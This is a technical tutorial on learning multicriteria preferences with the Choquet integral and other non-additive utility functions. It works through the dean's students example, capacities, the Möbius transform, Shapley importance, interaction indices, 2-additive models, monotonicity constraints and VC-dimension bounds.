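# Learning preferences over options with several criteria using the Choquet integral and other non-additive utility functions

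## Why a weighted sum of scores can fail to represent preferences

Multicriteria decision making is the study of choices between options that differ on several criteria, as flats differ in rent, size and distance from work. Preference learning uses some of a person's judgements about such options to infer a function that predicts the person's other judgements. This function is usually a weighted sum of scores, one for each criterion. A weighted sum is simple and often good enough, but it cannot represent the preferences of someone for whom the value of one quality depends on how much of another the option has. Non-additive utility functions can represent such preferences. The best known is the Choquet integral, which combines scores using a weight for every group of criteria as well as for each criterion by itself.

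### Options, criteria and data

Options are the things a person compares, and criteria are the respects in which the person judges them. Let N be the set of criteria and n their number. An option x is a list of levels (x_1, …, x_n), one for each criterion, such as a rent of 900 euros and a size of 40 square metres. Since levels come in different units, each criterion i needs a scale u_i, a function that turns a level into a score for how satisfactory it is. A rent of 900 euros might score 0.6 and a rent of 1,500 only 0.1. Herin (2025) points out in *Learning Preference Models* that the same formal setting applies to other subjects. For example, the n entries can be the payoffs of a bet in n possible states of the world, or the marks that n jury members give a candidate.

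A utility function U gives each option a number. It represents a person's preferences if U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when the person finds x at least as good as y. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if the person can compare any two options and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. It is harder to find a function simple enough to determine from a few comparisons and then apply to options the person has never seen.

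The answers come as ratings or comparisons. A rating is an overall number for one option, such as four stars for a hotel, and gives an equation that U should satisfy at least approximately. A comparison states that one option is better than another, or just as good, and gives an inequality or an equality between two values of U. A ranking is a set of comparisons. Ratings carry more information, but Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, find it somewhat odd to rely on them in decision theory, where one usually does not know what overall score an option should have. One could also ask how strongly a person prefers one option to another, but Mayag and Bouyssou (2019), in *Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model*, leave out such answers because they see no clear and reliable way to obtain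 them.

### The additive model and its independence condition

The weighted sum is

U(x) = w_1 u_1(x_1) + … + w_n u_n(x_n),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The additive value function is the more general

U(x) = v_1(x_1) + … + v_n(x_n),

where each v_i can be any function of the level on criterion i. If the scales are free, the difference is only one of notation, since v_i can absorb the weight. It becomes a real difference when somebody has fixed the scales beforehand, for instance by using marks out of 20 as scores, so that only the weights remain to be chosen.

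Both versions imply a strong condition. If two options have the same level on some criterion, that criterion adds the same number to both totals, so the shared level cannot affect which option comes out ahead. The full condition is called mutual preferential independence, and it applies to every set S of criteria. Suppose a person prefers one combination of levels on S to another when both options have the same levels on the remaining criteria. The person must then keep that preference if the levels on the remaining criteria change but are still the same for both options.

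This independence condition is convenient because it lets an interviewer ask how much rent a person would pay for ten more square metres without mentioning anything else about the flat. It is also nearly sufficient for additivity. Herin notes that a consistent ranking that satisfies it, together with some technical assumptions, always has an additive representation. The technical assumptions matter, because an example by Gonzales shows that independence alone does not guarantee another condition that additivity requires when only two criteria have levels that can be adjusted finely enough to offset changes elsewhere.

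### Failures that new weights or new scales repair

A weighted sum can fail to represent a person's preferences even when they satisfy independence. Distinguishing these cases is useful because they have a much simpler remedy than a new kind of function.

In *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch describes a school that weights mathematics, physics and literature in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. A student with marks of 18, 16 and 10 gets 15.25 and an all-rounder with 14, 15 and 15 gets 14.6, although the school would rather put the all-rounder first. A third student, with 10, 12 and 18, comes last. Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would correct the ranking, giving the all-rounder 14.7, the first student 14.2 and the third 13.8. But the school also believes that each science should count for more than literature. The first student leads the all-rounder by four marks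 in mathematics and one in physics, and trails by five in literature, so no weights can put the all-rounder ahead unless at least one science weighs less than literature.

Grabisch and Labreuche give an example with two criteria. One option scores 0.4 on both, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 1 and 0. A person who likes balance prefers the first option and is indifferent between the other two. The indifference forces the two weights to be equal, so the unbalanced options get 0.5 each and the balanced one gets only 0.4. No choice of weights fixes this, but a change of scale does. If the levels scored 0.4 should be scored 0.6, the balanced option gets 0.6 and wins. Grabisch and Labreuche treat the scores as fixed and conclude that the pair of criteria needs its own weight, but this example alone does not justify that conclusion if the scales can still be learned.

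### The dean's students

Neither remedy touches the standard example, which Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues, in *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning*, recount. Four students have these marks out of 20:

| Subject | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Statistics | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Language | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

The dean prefers B to A because, for a student who is good at mathematics, language matters more than statistics. But the dean prefers C to D because, for a student who is bad at mathematics, statistics matters more than language. These preferences are consistent. The order B, A, C, D satisfies both, so some utility function represents them.

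It cannot be a weighted sum of the marks. Let the weights be w_M, w_S and w_L. To put B above A they must satisfy

16w_M + 11w_S + 9w_L > 16w_M + 13w_S + 7w_L.

The mathematics terms cancel and leave 2w_L > 2w_S, so language weighs more than statistics. To put C above D the weights must satisfy

6w_M + 13w_S + 7w_L > 6w_M + 11w_S + 9w_L.

The mathematics terms cancel again and leave w_S > w_L, so language weighs less than statistics. (Equal weights merely tie both pairs: A and B have 36 marks each, C and D have 26.)

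Perhaps the marks are poor scores, and two points of statistics at the top of the scale are worth less than two points lower down. Mayag and Bouyssou therefore repeat the argument with arbitrary scales. The preference for B over A now requires

w_S u_S(11) + w_L u_L(9) > w_S u_S(13) + w_L u_L(7),

and the preference for C over D requires the same inequality with its direction reversed. No scales satisfy both, whatever their shape; it would not even help to let a score fall as the mark rises. The reason is plain from the table. In statistics and language, A has the same marks as C, and B the same as D. All that changes from the first comparison to the second is the mathematics mark, which the two students share each time, and under independence a shared mark cannot matter.

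Although the dean gave only two answers, they are probably not a mistake, because the dean's reason for them applies to any number of other students. The faculty could, however, avoid the problem by choosing better criteria. Grabisch remarks that people tend to avoid interacting criteria by constructing independent ones. Here, the faculty could replace mathematics and statistics with a single criterion, the better of the two marks, and weight it 0.6 against 0.4 for language. B then scores 13.2 and A 12.4, while C scores 10.6 and D 10.2, which matches the dean's preferences. But this repair requires someone to know in advance that mathematics and statistics overlap, and that taking the better mark is the right way to combine them. A program that has only the dean's answers lacks this information, and with ten criteria there would be 45 pairs to check for overlap.

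The dean's preferences are still compatible with a weaker condition, that a higher mark in any one subject counts in a student's favour with the other marks fixed at any level. Herin calls the corresponding condition weak separability. Every function of the form F(u_1(x_1), …, u_n(x_n)) satisfies it, provided that F never falls when a score rises. So one can drop additivity and keep a separate scale for each criterion. The Choquet integral is one candidate for F, and Mayag and Bouyssou show that it can reproduce both of the dean's preferences from the raw marks.

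### Complementary and substitutable criteria

Two criteria are complementary for a person if doing well on both is worth more than the sum of what doing well on each alone is worth. They are substitutable, or redundant, if doing well on both is worth less than that sum. An additive function cannot represent either case because it always makes the two equal.

Speed and low emissions can be complementary criteria when choosing a journey. A traveller who cares somewhat about the environment may see little value in a fast trip that pollutes heavily or a clean one that takes two days, but a lot of value in a trip that is tolerable on both criteria.

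Herin illustrates substitutable criteria with a mayor choosing a site for a railway station. A good metro connection and a central location both make a station easy to reach, so a station that has one gains less from the other. If all the sites have excellent metro connections, the mayor prefers a cheap site on the outskirts to an expensive central one. If they all have poor connections, the mayor is willing to pay for the centre. With scores from 0 to 10 for connection, centrality and economy, the first preference ranks (10, 0, 10) above (10, 10, 5), and the second ranks (3, 10, 5) at least as high as (3, 0, 10). In a weighted sum, the first requires the weight of economy to be more than twice that of centrality, and the second requires it to be at most twice. No weights satisfy both conditions. The dean's preferences led to the same contradiction, with mathematics in the role of the metro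 connection.

The two comparisons prove only that some of the subjects interact. The dean may well treat mathematics and statistics as substitutes, but other explanations fit the comparisons equally well.

### Where the Choquet integral came from

The mathematics of weighting groups is older than its use for preferences. Choquet (1954), in *Theory of capacities*, began with Newtonian capacity, which is roughly the amount of electric charge that a body of a given shape can hold. He asked whether a set has the same capacity when it is approximated from the inside as from the outside. Capacity is not additive, since two bodies together can hold less than the sum of what each holds alone. To answer the question, Choquet systematically studied non-additive functions of sets. Later writers usually date the work to 1953.

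Decision theorists began using the Choquet integral in the 1980s to model choices under uncertainty. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler, 1989) assigns weights to sets of possible states of the world rather than to groups of criteria. These weights are probabilities, but the probabilities of two sets that don't overlap need not sum to the probability of their union. This accommodates the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in a way that no additive probabilities can explain.

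From 1985 on, Japanese researchers applied the Choquet integral and the related Sugeno integral to practical problems with several criteria, such as evaluating the quality of wood and of printed colour images. Grabisch wrote a survey in 1996 to make these methods known in Europe. Grabisch and Labreuche concede that the early multicriteria work was rather intuitive, whereas Schmeidler had supplied axioms almost from the start. Machine learning researchers took up the integral later still. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes two communities, one rooted in operations research and the other in AI, that both build decision models but make different assumptions and judge success by different criteria. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) uses layers of Choquet integrals to make the predictions in a concept-based neural network.

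### The price of weighting groups

Computing a Choquet integral requires sorting an option's scores, which makes sense only if a score of 0.5 for rent means the same degree of satisfaction as a score of 0.5 for size. Scales with this property are called commensurate, and an additive function does not need them. Mayag and Bouyssou admit that there is no consensus on exactly what commensurability means or how to test for it.

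The greater difficulty is the number of weights. A set of n criteria has 2^n groups, including the empty group and the full set, whose weights are fixed at 0 and 1. That leaves 2^n − 2 weights to find, which is 6 for three criteria, 1,022 for ten, and 1,048,574 for twenty. A weighted sum with known scales needs 2, 9 and 19 respectively, and Grabisch warns that identifying even these is not trivial. One could find the group weights directly by asking the person to judge one invented option for each group, satisfactory on the criteria in that group and unsatisfactory on the rest. But the number of questions roughly doubles with each new criterion, and Grabisch and Labreuche doubt that people are comfortable comparing options that do not correspond to anything real. Real options are easier to compare, but each answer gives only one inequality. A dean who ranks eight students from best to worst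 gives seven inequalities, since the other comparisons follow from those, and with ten subjects these seven would have to determine 1,022 weights.

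## How the Choquet integral values an option and expresses interaction

The Choquet integral combines an option's scores by means of a capacity, a function μ that gives every group of criteria a weight and meets three conditions:

- μ(∅) = 0, so the empty group has no weight.
- μ(N) = 1, so the full set of criteria has weight 1.
- μ(A) ≤ μ(B) whenever B contains all the criteria in A, so a group never loses weight when a criterion joins it.

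Some authors call a capacity a fuzzy measure. A capacity is additive if the weight of every group equals the sum of its members' weights, but the definition does not require this. If two criteria each have a weight of 0.3 alone, their joint weight can be anything from 0.3 to 1.

*A Representation of Preferences by the Choquet Integral* (Mayag, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2011) explains these weights with binary options, which are invented options that are satisfactory on some criteria (score 1) and neutral on the rest (score 0). The value of a binary option equals the capacity of the group of criteria on which it is satisfactory. If rent and size have a joint weight of 0.7, a flat that is satisfactory on both and neutral on all other criteria has a value of 0.7.

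### From group weights to the value of an option

A capacity thus gives values only for the 2^n binary options. Grabisch and Labreuche value the others by splitting each option into parts. In their example of the person who likes balance, suppose each of the two criteria weighs 0.3 alone and the two together weigh 1. The options that score 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other are then worth 0.3 each. The option that scores 0.4 on both is worth 0.4 times the value of a fully satisfactory option, or 0.4, so it ranks first of the three. An option with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 can be split into 0.2 on both criteria plus a further 0.6 on the second. These parts are worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the option is worth 0.38.

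The same procedure works for any number of criteria. Write z_i for the score u_i(x_i), and sort the scores from lowest to highest, z_(1) ≤ z_(2) ≤ … ≤ z_(n), with z_(0) = 0. Multiply each rise from one score to the next by the capacity of the criteria whose scores reach the top of that rise, and add the products:

U(x) = (z_(1) − z_(0)) μ(A_(1)) + (z_(2) − z_(1)) μ(A_(2)) + … + (z_(n) − z_(n−1)) μ(A_(n)),

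where A_(k) contains the criteria in positions k to n of the sorted list. Tied criteria can go in either order, because the rise between them is zero.

Mayag and Bouyssou list several capacities that reproduce the dean's preferences when the marks themselves serve as scores. One of them, with M for mathematics, S for statistics and L for language, is:

| Group | M | S | L | M, S | M, L | S, L | M, S, L |
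|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Student A has 7 in language, 13 in statistics and 16 in mathematics. All three marks reach 7, which contributes 7 × 1 = 7. Only statistics and mathematics reach 13, and this rise of 6 contributes 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Mathematics alone reaches 16, and this rise of 3 contributes 3 × 0 = 0. Student A is therefore worth 8.5. The other students work the same way:

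| Student | Lowest rise | Middle rise | Top rise | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 1 | 6 × 0.25 (M, S) | 3 × 0 (M) | 8.5 |
| B | 9 × 1 | 2 × 0.25 (M, S) | 5 × 0 (M) | 9.5 |
| C | 6 × 1 | 1 × 0.25 (S, L) | 6 × 0.25 (S) | 7.75 |
| D | 6 × 1 | 3 × 0.25 (S, L) | 2 × 0.25 (S) | 7.25 |

B comes out above A and C above D, as the dean wants.

The value always lies between an option's lowest and highest scores, so a student with 12 in every subject has a value of 12. It never falls when a score rises. Adding a constant to every score adds it to the value, and multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies the value by it. But rescaling only one criterion can change which groups enter the sum, so the scales must be commensurate.

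### A different weighted sum for each ordering

Collecting the terms by score instead of by rise gives

U(x) = Σ_k z_(k) [μ(A_(k)) − μ(A_(k+1))], with A_(n+1) = ∅.

The number in brackets is the weight a criterion adds to the group of criteria that score higher. These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, so the formula is a weighted sum. Its weights stay the same as long as the order of the criteria by score stays the same.

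For A and B, whose best subject is mathematics and worst is language, the value is 0.25 × statistics + 0.75 × language. For C and D, whose best subject is statistics and worst is mathematics, it is 0.25 × statistics + 0.75 × mathematics. Language therefore counts three times as much as statistics in the first comparison and not at all in the second. Since C and D have the same mathematics mark, the one with the higher statistics mark has the higher value.

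Three criteria can be ordered in 6 ways and ten in 3,628,800, and each ordering has its own weighted sum. These sums are not independent, because all their weights come from the same capacity. When two scores tie, the sums for the two possible orderings are equal, so the value does not jump when one score overtakes the other.

Two options are comonotone if a single ordering of the criteria sorts the scores of both. A and B are comonotone, and so are C and D, but A and C are not. The Choquet integral is additive on comonotone options, meaning that adding their scores criterion by criterion gives an option whose value is the sum of their values. Adding the marks of A and B gives 32, 24 and 16, which is worth 18, or 8.5 + 9.5. Adding the marks of A and C gives 22, 26 and 14, which is worth 17, although the separate values of A and C sum to only 16.25. The combined value is higher because A's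 surplus in mathematics makes up for C's weakness there.

This property characterises the integral. Marichal's *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) presents a theorem, which goes back to Schmeidler, that a function must be a Choquet integral for some capacity if it never falls when a score rises, is additive on comonotone options, and gives 1 to an option that scores 1 on every criterion. The additivity condition is strong, because it makes the model as rigid as a weighted sum among options whose scores put the criteria in the same order.

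Grabisch and Labreuche also defend the rule for its simplicity. Options with n scores between 0 and 1 are points in an n-dimensional cube, and the binary options are its corners. The values of all other options have to be interpolated from the values at the corners. Several linear interpolations use only n + 1 corners for each point, and the Choquet integral is the one whose formula has no constant terms. The multilinear model, another way to use a capacity, interpolates from all 2^n corners. This simplicity is a good reason to try the Choquet integral first, but it isn't evidence that people value intermediate options this way.

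### The Möbius transform

The weight of a group mixes what its members contribute separately with what they contribute together. The Möbius transform separates these contributions. It gives each group A a mass

m(A) = Σ_{B⊆A} (−1)^(|A|−|B|) μ(B),

where |A| is the number of criteria in A. The mass of a single criterion is just its weight. The mass of a pair is

m({i, j}) = μ({i, j}) − μ({i}) − μ({j}),

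the part of the pair's weight that its members do not explain. For a group of three, one subtracts the weights of the three pairs from the weight of the group and adds back the weights of the three single criteria. Adding up masses recovers the capacity:

μ(A) = Σ_{B⊆A} m(B).

The masses add up to 1, but some may be negative. A negative mass for a pair means that the two criteria together weigh less than the sum of their separate weights.

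The masses lead to a second form of the integral that needs no sorting. In the first form, replace each weight μ(A_(k)) by the sum of the masses of all groups inside A_(k). The mass of a particular group B then appears once for every rise whose top all the criteria in B reach. These rises start at zero and stop at the lowest score in B, so they add up to that score. Hence

U(x) = Σ_{B⊆N} m(B) × min_{i∈B} z_i.

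Each group contributes its mass times its lowest score. In the dean's capacity only two masses differ from zero: 0.25 for statistics and 0.75 for the pair of mathematics and language. The whole table of weights therefore reduces to

U = 0.25 × statistics + 0.75 × min(mathematics, language).

For student A this is 3.25 + 5.25 = 8.5, as before. The formula also shows that using this capacity means assuming the dean values the weaker of a student's mathematics and language marks and gives no credit for any surplus in the stronger one.

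The second form is what makes learning tractable. When the scales are known, the lowest score in each group is a known number, and the only unknowns are the masses, each multiplied by such a number. A rating then gives a linear equation in the masses and a comparison gives a linear inequality. The dean's preference for B over A becomes

m(L) + m(ML) + m(SL) + m(MSL) > m(S) + m(MS),

and the preference for C over D becomes

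m(S) > m(L) + m(SL).

The masses of pairs and larger groups, which are all zero in a weighted sum, allow both inequalities to hold. The requirement that adding a criterion never lowers a group's weight is also linear in the masses. Finding a capacity that fits a set of comparisons is therefore a linear programme, a search for numbers that satisfy linear inequalities, which computers can do efficiently. The problem is no longer linear if one also has to learn the scales, because unknown masses then multiply unknown scores.

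### Minimum, maximum and averages as special cases

Several familiar rules are Choquet integrals with a particular kind of capacity:

| Rule | Capacity | Value of student A |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 for the full set, 0 for every other group | 7 |
| Maximum | 1 for every group except the empty one | 16 |
| Weighted sum | Additive | 12 with equal weights |
| Ordered weighted average | The same for all groups of the same size | 13 for the median |

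An ordered weighted average attaches its weights to positions in the sorted list: w_1 to the lowest score, w_2 to the next, and so on. The capacity of a group of s criteria is then the sum of the last s weights. The median of three scores puts all the weight on the middle position, so each single criterion has capacity 0 and each pair has capacity 1. Such a rule can favour balanced or unbalanced options, but it treats all criteria alike. The general Choquet integral can also favour one criterion over another. A weighted sum can do that too, but it cannot take balance into account.

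The Choquet integral can also give a criterion a veto. Grabisch and Labreuche note that if every group of criteria that lacks criterion i has weight 0, an option's value can never exceed its score on i.

In Marichal, in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, the degree of orness locates a capacity between the minimum and the maximum. It compares the integral's average value, over all combinations of scores between 0 and 1, with the averages of those two rules. In terms of masses it is

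orness = (1/(n−1)) Σ_{A≠∅} [(n−|A|)/(|A|+1)] m(A).

The minimum has orness 0, the maximum has orness 1, and every weighted sum has orness 0.5. Marichal interprets a value below 0.5 as meaning that the decision maker is intolerant and demands that most criteria be satisfied. The dean's capacity has orness 0.25.

### Shapley importance

The weight of a criterion by itself is a poor guide to how much it matters. Mathematics and language each weigh 0 in the dean's capacity, yet one more mark in language raises student A's value by 0.75. A better measure takes account of what the criterion adds to each group it can join:

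φ_i = Σ_{A⊆N\{i}} [|A|! (n−|A|−1)!/n!] × [μ(A ∪ {i}) − μ(A)].

This is the Shapley importance of criterion i. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game, and Murofushi applied it to criteria in 1992. If the criteria join an empty group one at a time in random order, the first factor, which contains the factorials, is the probability that exactly the criteria in A precede i. φ_i is therefore the average weight that i adds when it joins.

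When three criteria are added in random order, each comes first with probability 1/3, last with probability 1/3, and second after each of the other two with probability 1/6. Mathematics adds nothing if it comes first or second after statistics, and 0.75 if it comes second after language or last. Its importance is therefore 0.75/6 + 0.75/3 = 0.375. Language also has an importance of 0.375, and statistics has 0.25. The importances always add up to 1.

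Masses give the same result faster, because the mass of each group splits equally among its members:

φ_i = Σ_{A∋i} m(A)/|A|.

Mathematics and language share a mass of 0.75 and get 0.375 each, and statistics keeps its own 0.25.

One could weight the groups differently in the average. Marichal recounts the standard argument for Shapley's weights, which is that only they give importances that are linear in the capacity, do not depend on how the criteria are labeled, are zero for a criterion that never adds anything, and sum to 1.

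### The interaction index

Importance alone cannot tell very different rules apart. With three criteria, the minimum, the maximum and the plain average all give each criterion an importance of 1/3. The difference lies in how the criteria combine. For two criteria i and j and a group A that contains neither, the quantity

Δ_ij(A) = μ(A ∪ {i, j}) − μ(A ∪ {i}) − μ(A ∪ {j}) + μ(A)

is what i and j add to A jointly, minus the sum of what each adds to A alone. The interaction index, which Murofushi and Soneda introduced in 1993, averages this quantity over all such groups:

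I_ij = Σ_{A⊆N\{i,j}} [|A|! (n−|A|−2)!/(n−1)!] × Δ_ij(A).

It lies between −1 and 1. A positive index means that the criteria are complementary on average, and a negative one means that they are substitutable on average. In terms of masses,

I_ij = Σ_{A⊇{i,j}} m(A)/(|A|−1).

Mathematics and language have an interaction of 0.75 in the dean's capacity, and the other two pairs have none. With three criteria, every pair has an interaction of 0.5 under the minimum, −0.5 under the maximum and 0 under a weighted sum.

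Because the index is an average, it can be 0 even when criteria interact, if the interactions cancel. The median of three scores is an example. Without the third criterion, the other two are complementary, since each weighs 0 alone and the pair weighs 1, so Δ_ij is 1. With the third criterion present, either of the two is enough to bring the weight to 1, so Δ_ij is −1. The index for every pair is therefore 0 and every importance is 1/3, as for the plain average, although the median gives student A 13 and the average gives 12. An interaction index for all three criteria together would distinguish the median from the average.

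### What positive and negative interaction reward

The indices describe the integral completely if no group of more than two criteria has a mass. Capacities of this kind are called 2-additive, and restricting the size of groups in this way also keeps the number of unknowns down. The lower of two scores is half their sum minus half the gap between them:

min(z_i, z_j) = (z_i + z_j)/2 − |z_i − z_j|/2.

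Putting this into the second form of the integral splits the mass of each pair equally between its members, which produces the Shapley importances, and leaves a term for the gap:

U(x) = Σ_i φ_i z_i − ½ Σ_{pairs {i,j}} I_ij |z_i − z_j|.

For student A, the importance-weighted sum is 0.375 × 16 + 0.25 × 13 + 0.375 × 7 = 11.875. The gap between mathematics and language is 9 marks, and half the interaction is 0.375. Subtracting their product, 3.375, from the sum gives 8.5 again.

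The gap term is needed to reproduce the dean's second preference. The importance-weighted sum alone would give D 8.375 and C 8.125. D's language mark is 3 above its mathematics mark, which lowers its value by 1.125, while C's is only 1 above, which reduces its value by 0.375. C therefore scores higher, with 7.75 against 7.25. Positive interaction favours balance because a good score on one criterion loses part of its value if the score on the other is worse.

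Negative interaction turns the deduction into a bonus. Herin represents the preferences of the mayor who is choosing a station site with

U = (4/5) connection + (1/3) centrality + (1/5) economy − (1/3) min(connection, centrality).

Centrality adds value here only to the extent that its score exceeds the connection score. With excellent connections, the cheap site on the outskirts has a value of 10 and the expensive central site 9, but with poor connections their values are 4.4 and 5.73. The interaction between connection and centrality is −1/3, so each point of difference between their scores adds 1/6 to the value, and the better score partly makes up for the worse one.

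Grabisch and Labreuche rewrite the formula with non-negative coefficients that sum to 1. Each pair with positive interaction contributes I_ij times its lower score, each pair with negative interaction contributes |I_ij| times its higher score, and each criterion contributes its score times φ_i − ½ Σ_{j≠i} |I_ij|. One can then read the coefficients as percentages. The mayor's function is 47% connection, 20% economy and 33% the higher of connection and centrality. Since no coefficient can be negative, the absolute values of a criterion's interactions add up to at most twice its importance. Mathematics and language are at this limit in the dean's capacity, so neither adds value without the other.

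This does not establish that the dean regards mathematics and language as complementary. The repair from the previous section, 0.6 times the higher of the mathematics and statistics scores plus 0.4 times the language score, is also a Choquet integral, and it reproduces the same two preferences with no interaction between mathematics and language. Its interaction between mathematics and statistics is −0.6, and its orness is 0.7 instead of 0.25. The more capacities fit the same answers, the less one can trust the indices of any one of them.

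### The indices as averages over all options

Both indices are computed from the capacity, which describes only binary options, but they also apply to other options, by a result that Grabisch and Labreuche trace to Marichal's *Aggregation Operators for Multicriteria Decision Aid* (1998). If all combinations of scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the Shapley importance of criterion i is the average rate at which U rises with z_i. With the dean's capacity, U rises by 0.75 per point of mathematics when the mathematics score is below the language score, and does not rise when it is above. Each case covers half of all combinations, so the average rate is 0.375.

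For two criteria, the corresponding quantity is the change in U when both scores go from 0 to 1, minus the changes when each score changes alone, with the other scores held fixed. I_ij is the average of this quantity over all values of the other scores. Bouyssou and colleagues also state the result for pairs with ordinary partial derivatives, but that version is false. The integral is linear within each ordering of the scores, so its mixed second derivative is zero except where scores tie, and the average would be zero for every capacity. Grabisch and Labreuche report another interpretation, from Kojadinovic, in which I_ij is the change in the average weight of criterion i when criterion j goes from being the least satisfied criterion to the most satisfied. For the dean, the weight of mathematics goes from 0 when language is the worst mark to 0.75 when language is the best.

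These averages treat every combination of scores as equally likely, although real options often occupy only a small part of the cube. Among the dean's four students, mathematics has a weight of 0 for A and B and 0.75 for C and D, so its importance of 0.375 does not match its weight for any of them.

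## Limiting interaction to small groups of criteria

The dean's capacity has only two nonzero masses, one on a single subject and one on a pair. If an analyst assumes from the start that all larger groups have zero mass, there are far fewer numbers to find. Grabisch generalized this idea in 1997 by defining a capacity as k-additive if its Möbius mass is zero for every group of more than k criteria. A 1-additive capacity gives a weighted sum, and k = n imposes no restriction.

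A 2-additive capacity has n masses for single criteria and n(n−1)/2 for pairs, which makes n(n+1)/2 altogether. Since they add up to 1, the last one follows from the others. The numbers left to choose are:

| Criteria | Weighted sum | 2-additive | 3-additive | General capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 174 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 19 | 209 | 1,349 | 1,048,574 |

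The weights of single criteria and pairs determine all the others. Mayag and colleagues give the formula, for any group A of at least two criteria:

μ(A) = Σ_{{i,j}⊆A} μ({i, j}) − (|A| − 2) Σ_{i∈A} μ({i}).

An interviewer who asks about binary options therefore needs only those that are satisfactory on one or two criteria. With ten criteria there are 55 such options, which are easier to imagine than one that is satisfactory on six arbitrary criteria.

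Setting k = 2 assumes that two criteria interact equally strongly whatever else the option offers. For example, if speed and low emissions complement each other on a cheap journey, they must do so to the same degree on an expensive one. In the notation of the interaction index, Δ_ij(A) equals m({i, j}) for every group A, which is not true of the median of three scores.

The restriction also limits how strict or lenient an evaluation the model can represent. The absolute interactions of all pairs add up to at most 1, so with ten criteria (45 pairs) they average at most 0.022. Orness, which is 0 for the minimum and 1 for the maximum, must lie between (n−2)/(3(n−1)) and 1 minus that number for n criteria. The range is 0.17 to 0.83 for three criteria and 0.30 to 0.70 for ten, so the model cannot represent a committee that judges candidates by the worst of ten scores, which has an orness of 0.

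### Keeping the weights monotone

When criterion i joins a group A, the weight of the group changes by

m_i + Σ_{j∈A} m_ij,

where m_i and m_ij are short for the masses of the criterion and of the pair. This change must not be negative for any i and any A that lacks i. Each of the n criteria can join 2^(n−1) groups, so there are n·2^(n−1) inequalities, which is 5,120 for ten criteria and 10,485,760 for twenty. As Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani (2013), in *Efficient Learning of Classifiers Based on the 2-Additive Choquet Integral*, point out, setting k = 2 makes these inequalities shorter but leaves their number the same.

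Most of the monotonicity constraints are redundant. For a given i, the sum is smallest when A contains exactly the criteria whose pair with i has a negative mass, so it is enough that these negative masses together do not outweigh m_i. If m_i is 0.2 and the masses of its pairs with two other criteria are −0.1 and −0.15, the condition fails, because adding i to the group of those two criteria would lower the group's weight by 0.05.

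The difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which masses will turn out negative. Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani handle this with auxiliary variables. For each i and j they introduce a share α_ij of the mass m_i, which is set aside to cover a possible negative m_ij. The shares are non-negative and add up to at most 1 for each i, and the masses must satisfy m_i ≥ 0 and m_ij ≥ −α_ij m_i. These conditions amount to only 2n² inequalities, but some of them multiply two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. Taking the product itself as the unknown restores linearity. With t_ij in place of α_ij m_i, the conditions become

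t_ij ≥ 0, t_ij ≥ −m_ij, and Σ_j t_ij ≤ m_i.

The same t_ij can be used for both i and j, so ten criteria need 45 auxiliary variables and 100 inequalities, and twenty criteria need 190 variables and 400 inequalities.

Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani's other formulation writes every 2-additive Choquet integral as a weighted average of n² elementary rules: the n single scores, the lower score of each pair and the higher score of each pair. Monotonicity is guaranteed if the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023), an algorithm that searches for good options while questioning the user, uses this form to keep its linear programmes small. However, the coefficients are not unique, so they need to be interpreted with care. The lower and higher of two scores add up to the sum of the scores, so a coefficient of 0.1 on both the lower and the higher score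 has the same effect as 0.1 on each of the two single scores. Only the difference between a pair's two coefficients, which equals the pair's interaction, has a definite meaning.

### How many examples the model needs

Suppose a model accepts an option if the option's value exceeds some threshold and rejects it otherwise. The model's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of suitably chosen options that it can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A model with a high VC dimension can fit almost any data, including noise.

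For a general capacity, Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani prove in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral* that the VC dimension is at least the binomial coefficient C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), which grows like 2^n/√n, and at most 2^n. The lower bound comes from the binary options that satisfy exactly ⌊n/2⌋ of the n criteria. To accept any p of these options and reject the rest, one gives a mass of 1/p to the group of criteria that each accepted option satisfies. Every accepted option then has a value of 1/p, and every rejected one has a value of 0 because it lacks at least one criterion from each of those groups, so a threshold between 0 and 1/p separates them. With four criteria, for example, this works for any subset of the six options that satisfy two criteria. The upper bound holds because the integral is linear in the lowest scores of the 2^n − 1 non-empty groups of criteria, and a linear rule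 with d inputs and a threshold has a VC dimension of d + 1.

The construction also works for k-additive capacities, where it gives a lower bound of C(n, k) when k is below n/2. For pairs (k = 2), this lower bound is n(n−1)/2, and the argument for the upper bound gives n(n+1)/2 + 1.

| Criteria | VC dimension, 2-additive | VC dimension, general |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 8 |
| 5 | 10 to 16 | 10 to 32 |
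| 10 | 45 to 56 | 252 to 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 to 211 | 184,756 to 1,048,576 |

In statistical learning theory, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. With ten criteria, the general model would thus need between 4.5 and 23 times as many examples as the 2-additive one. With twenty criteria, the factor is between 900 and 5,500. The 2-additive model itself needs about four to six times as many examples as a weighted sum with ten criteria, which seems acceptable for a model that can represent 45 possible interactions.

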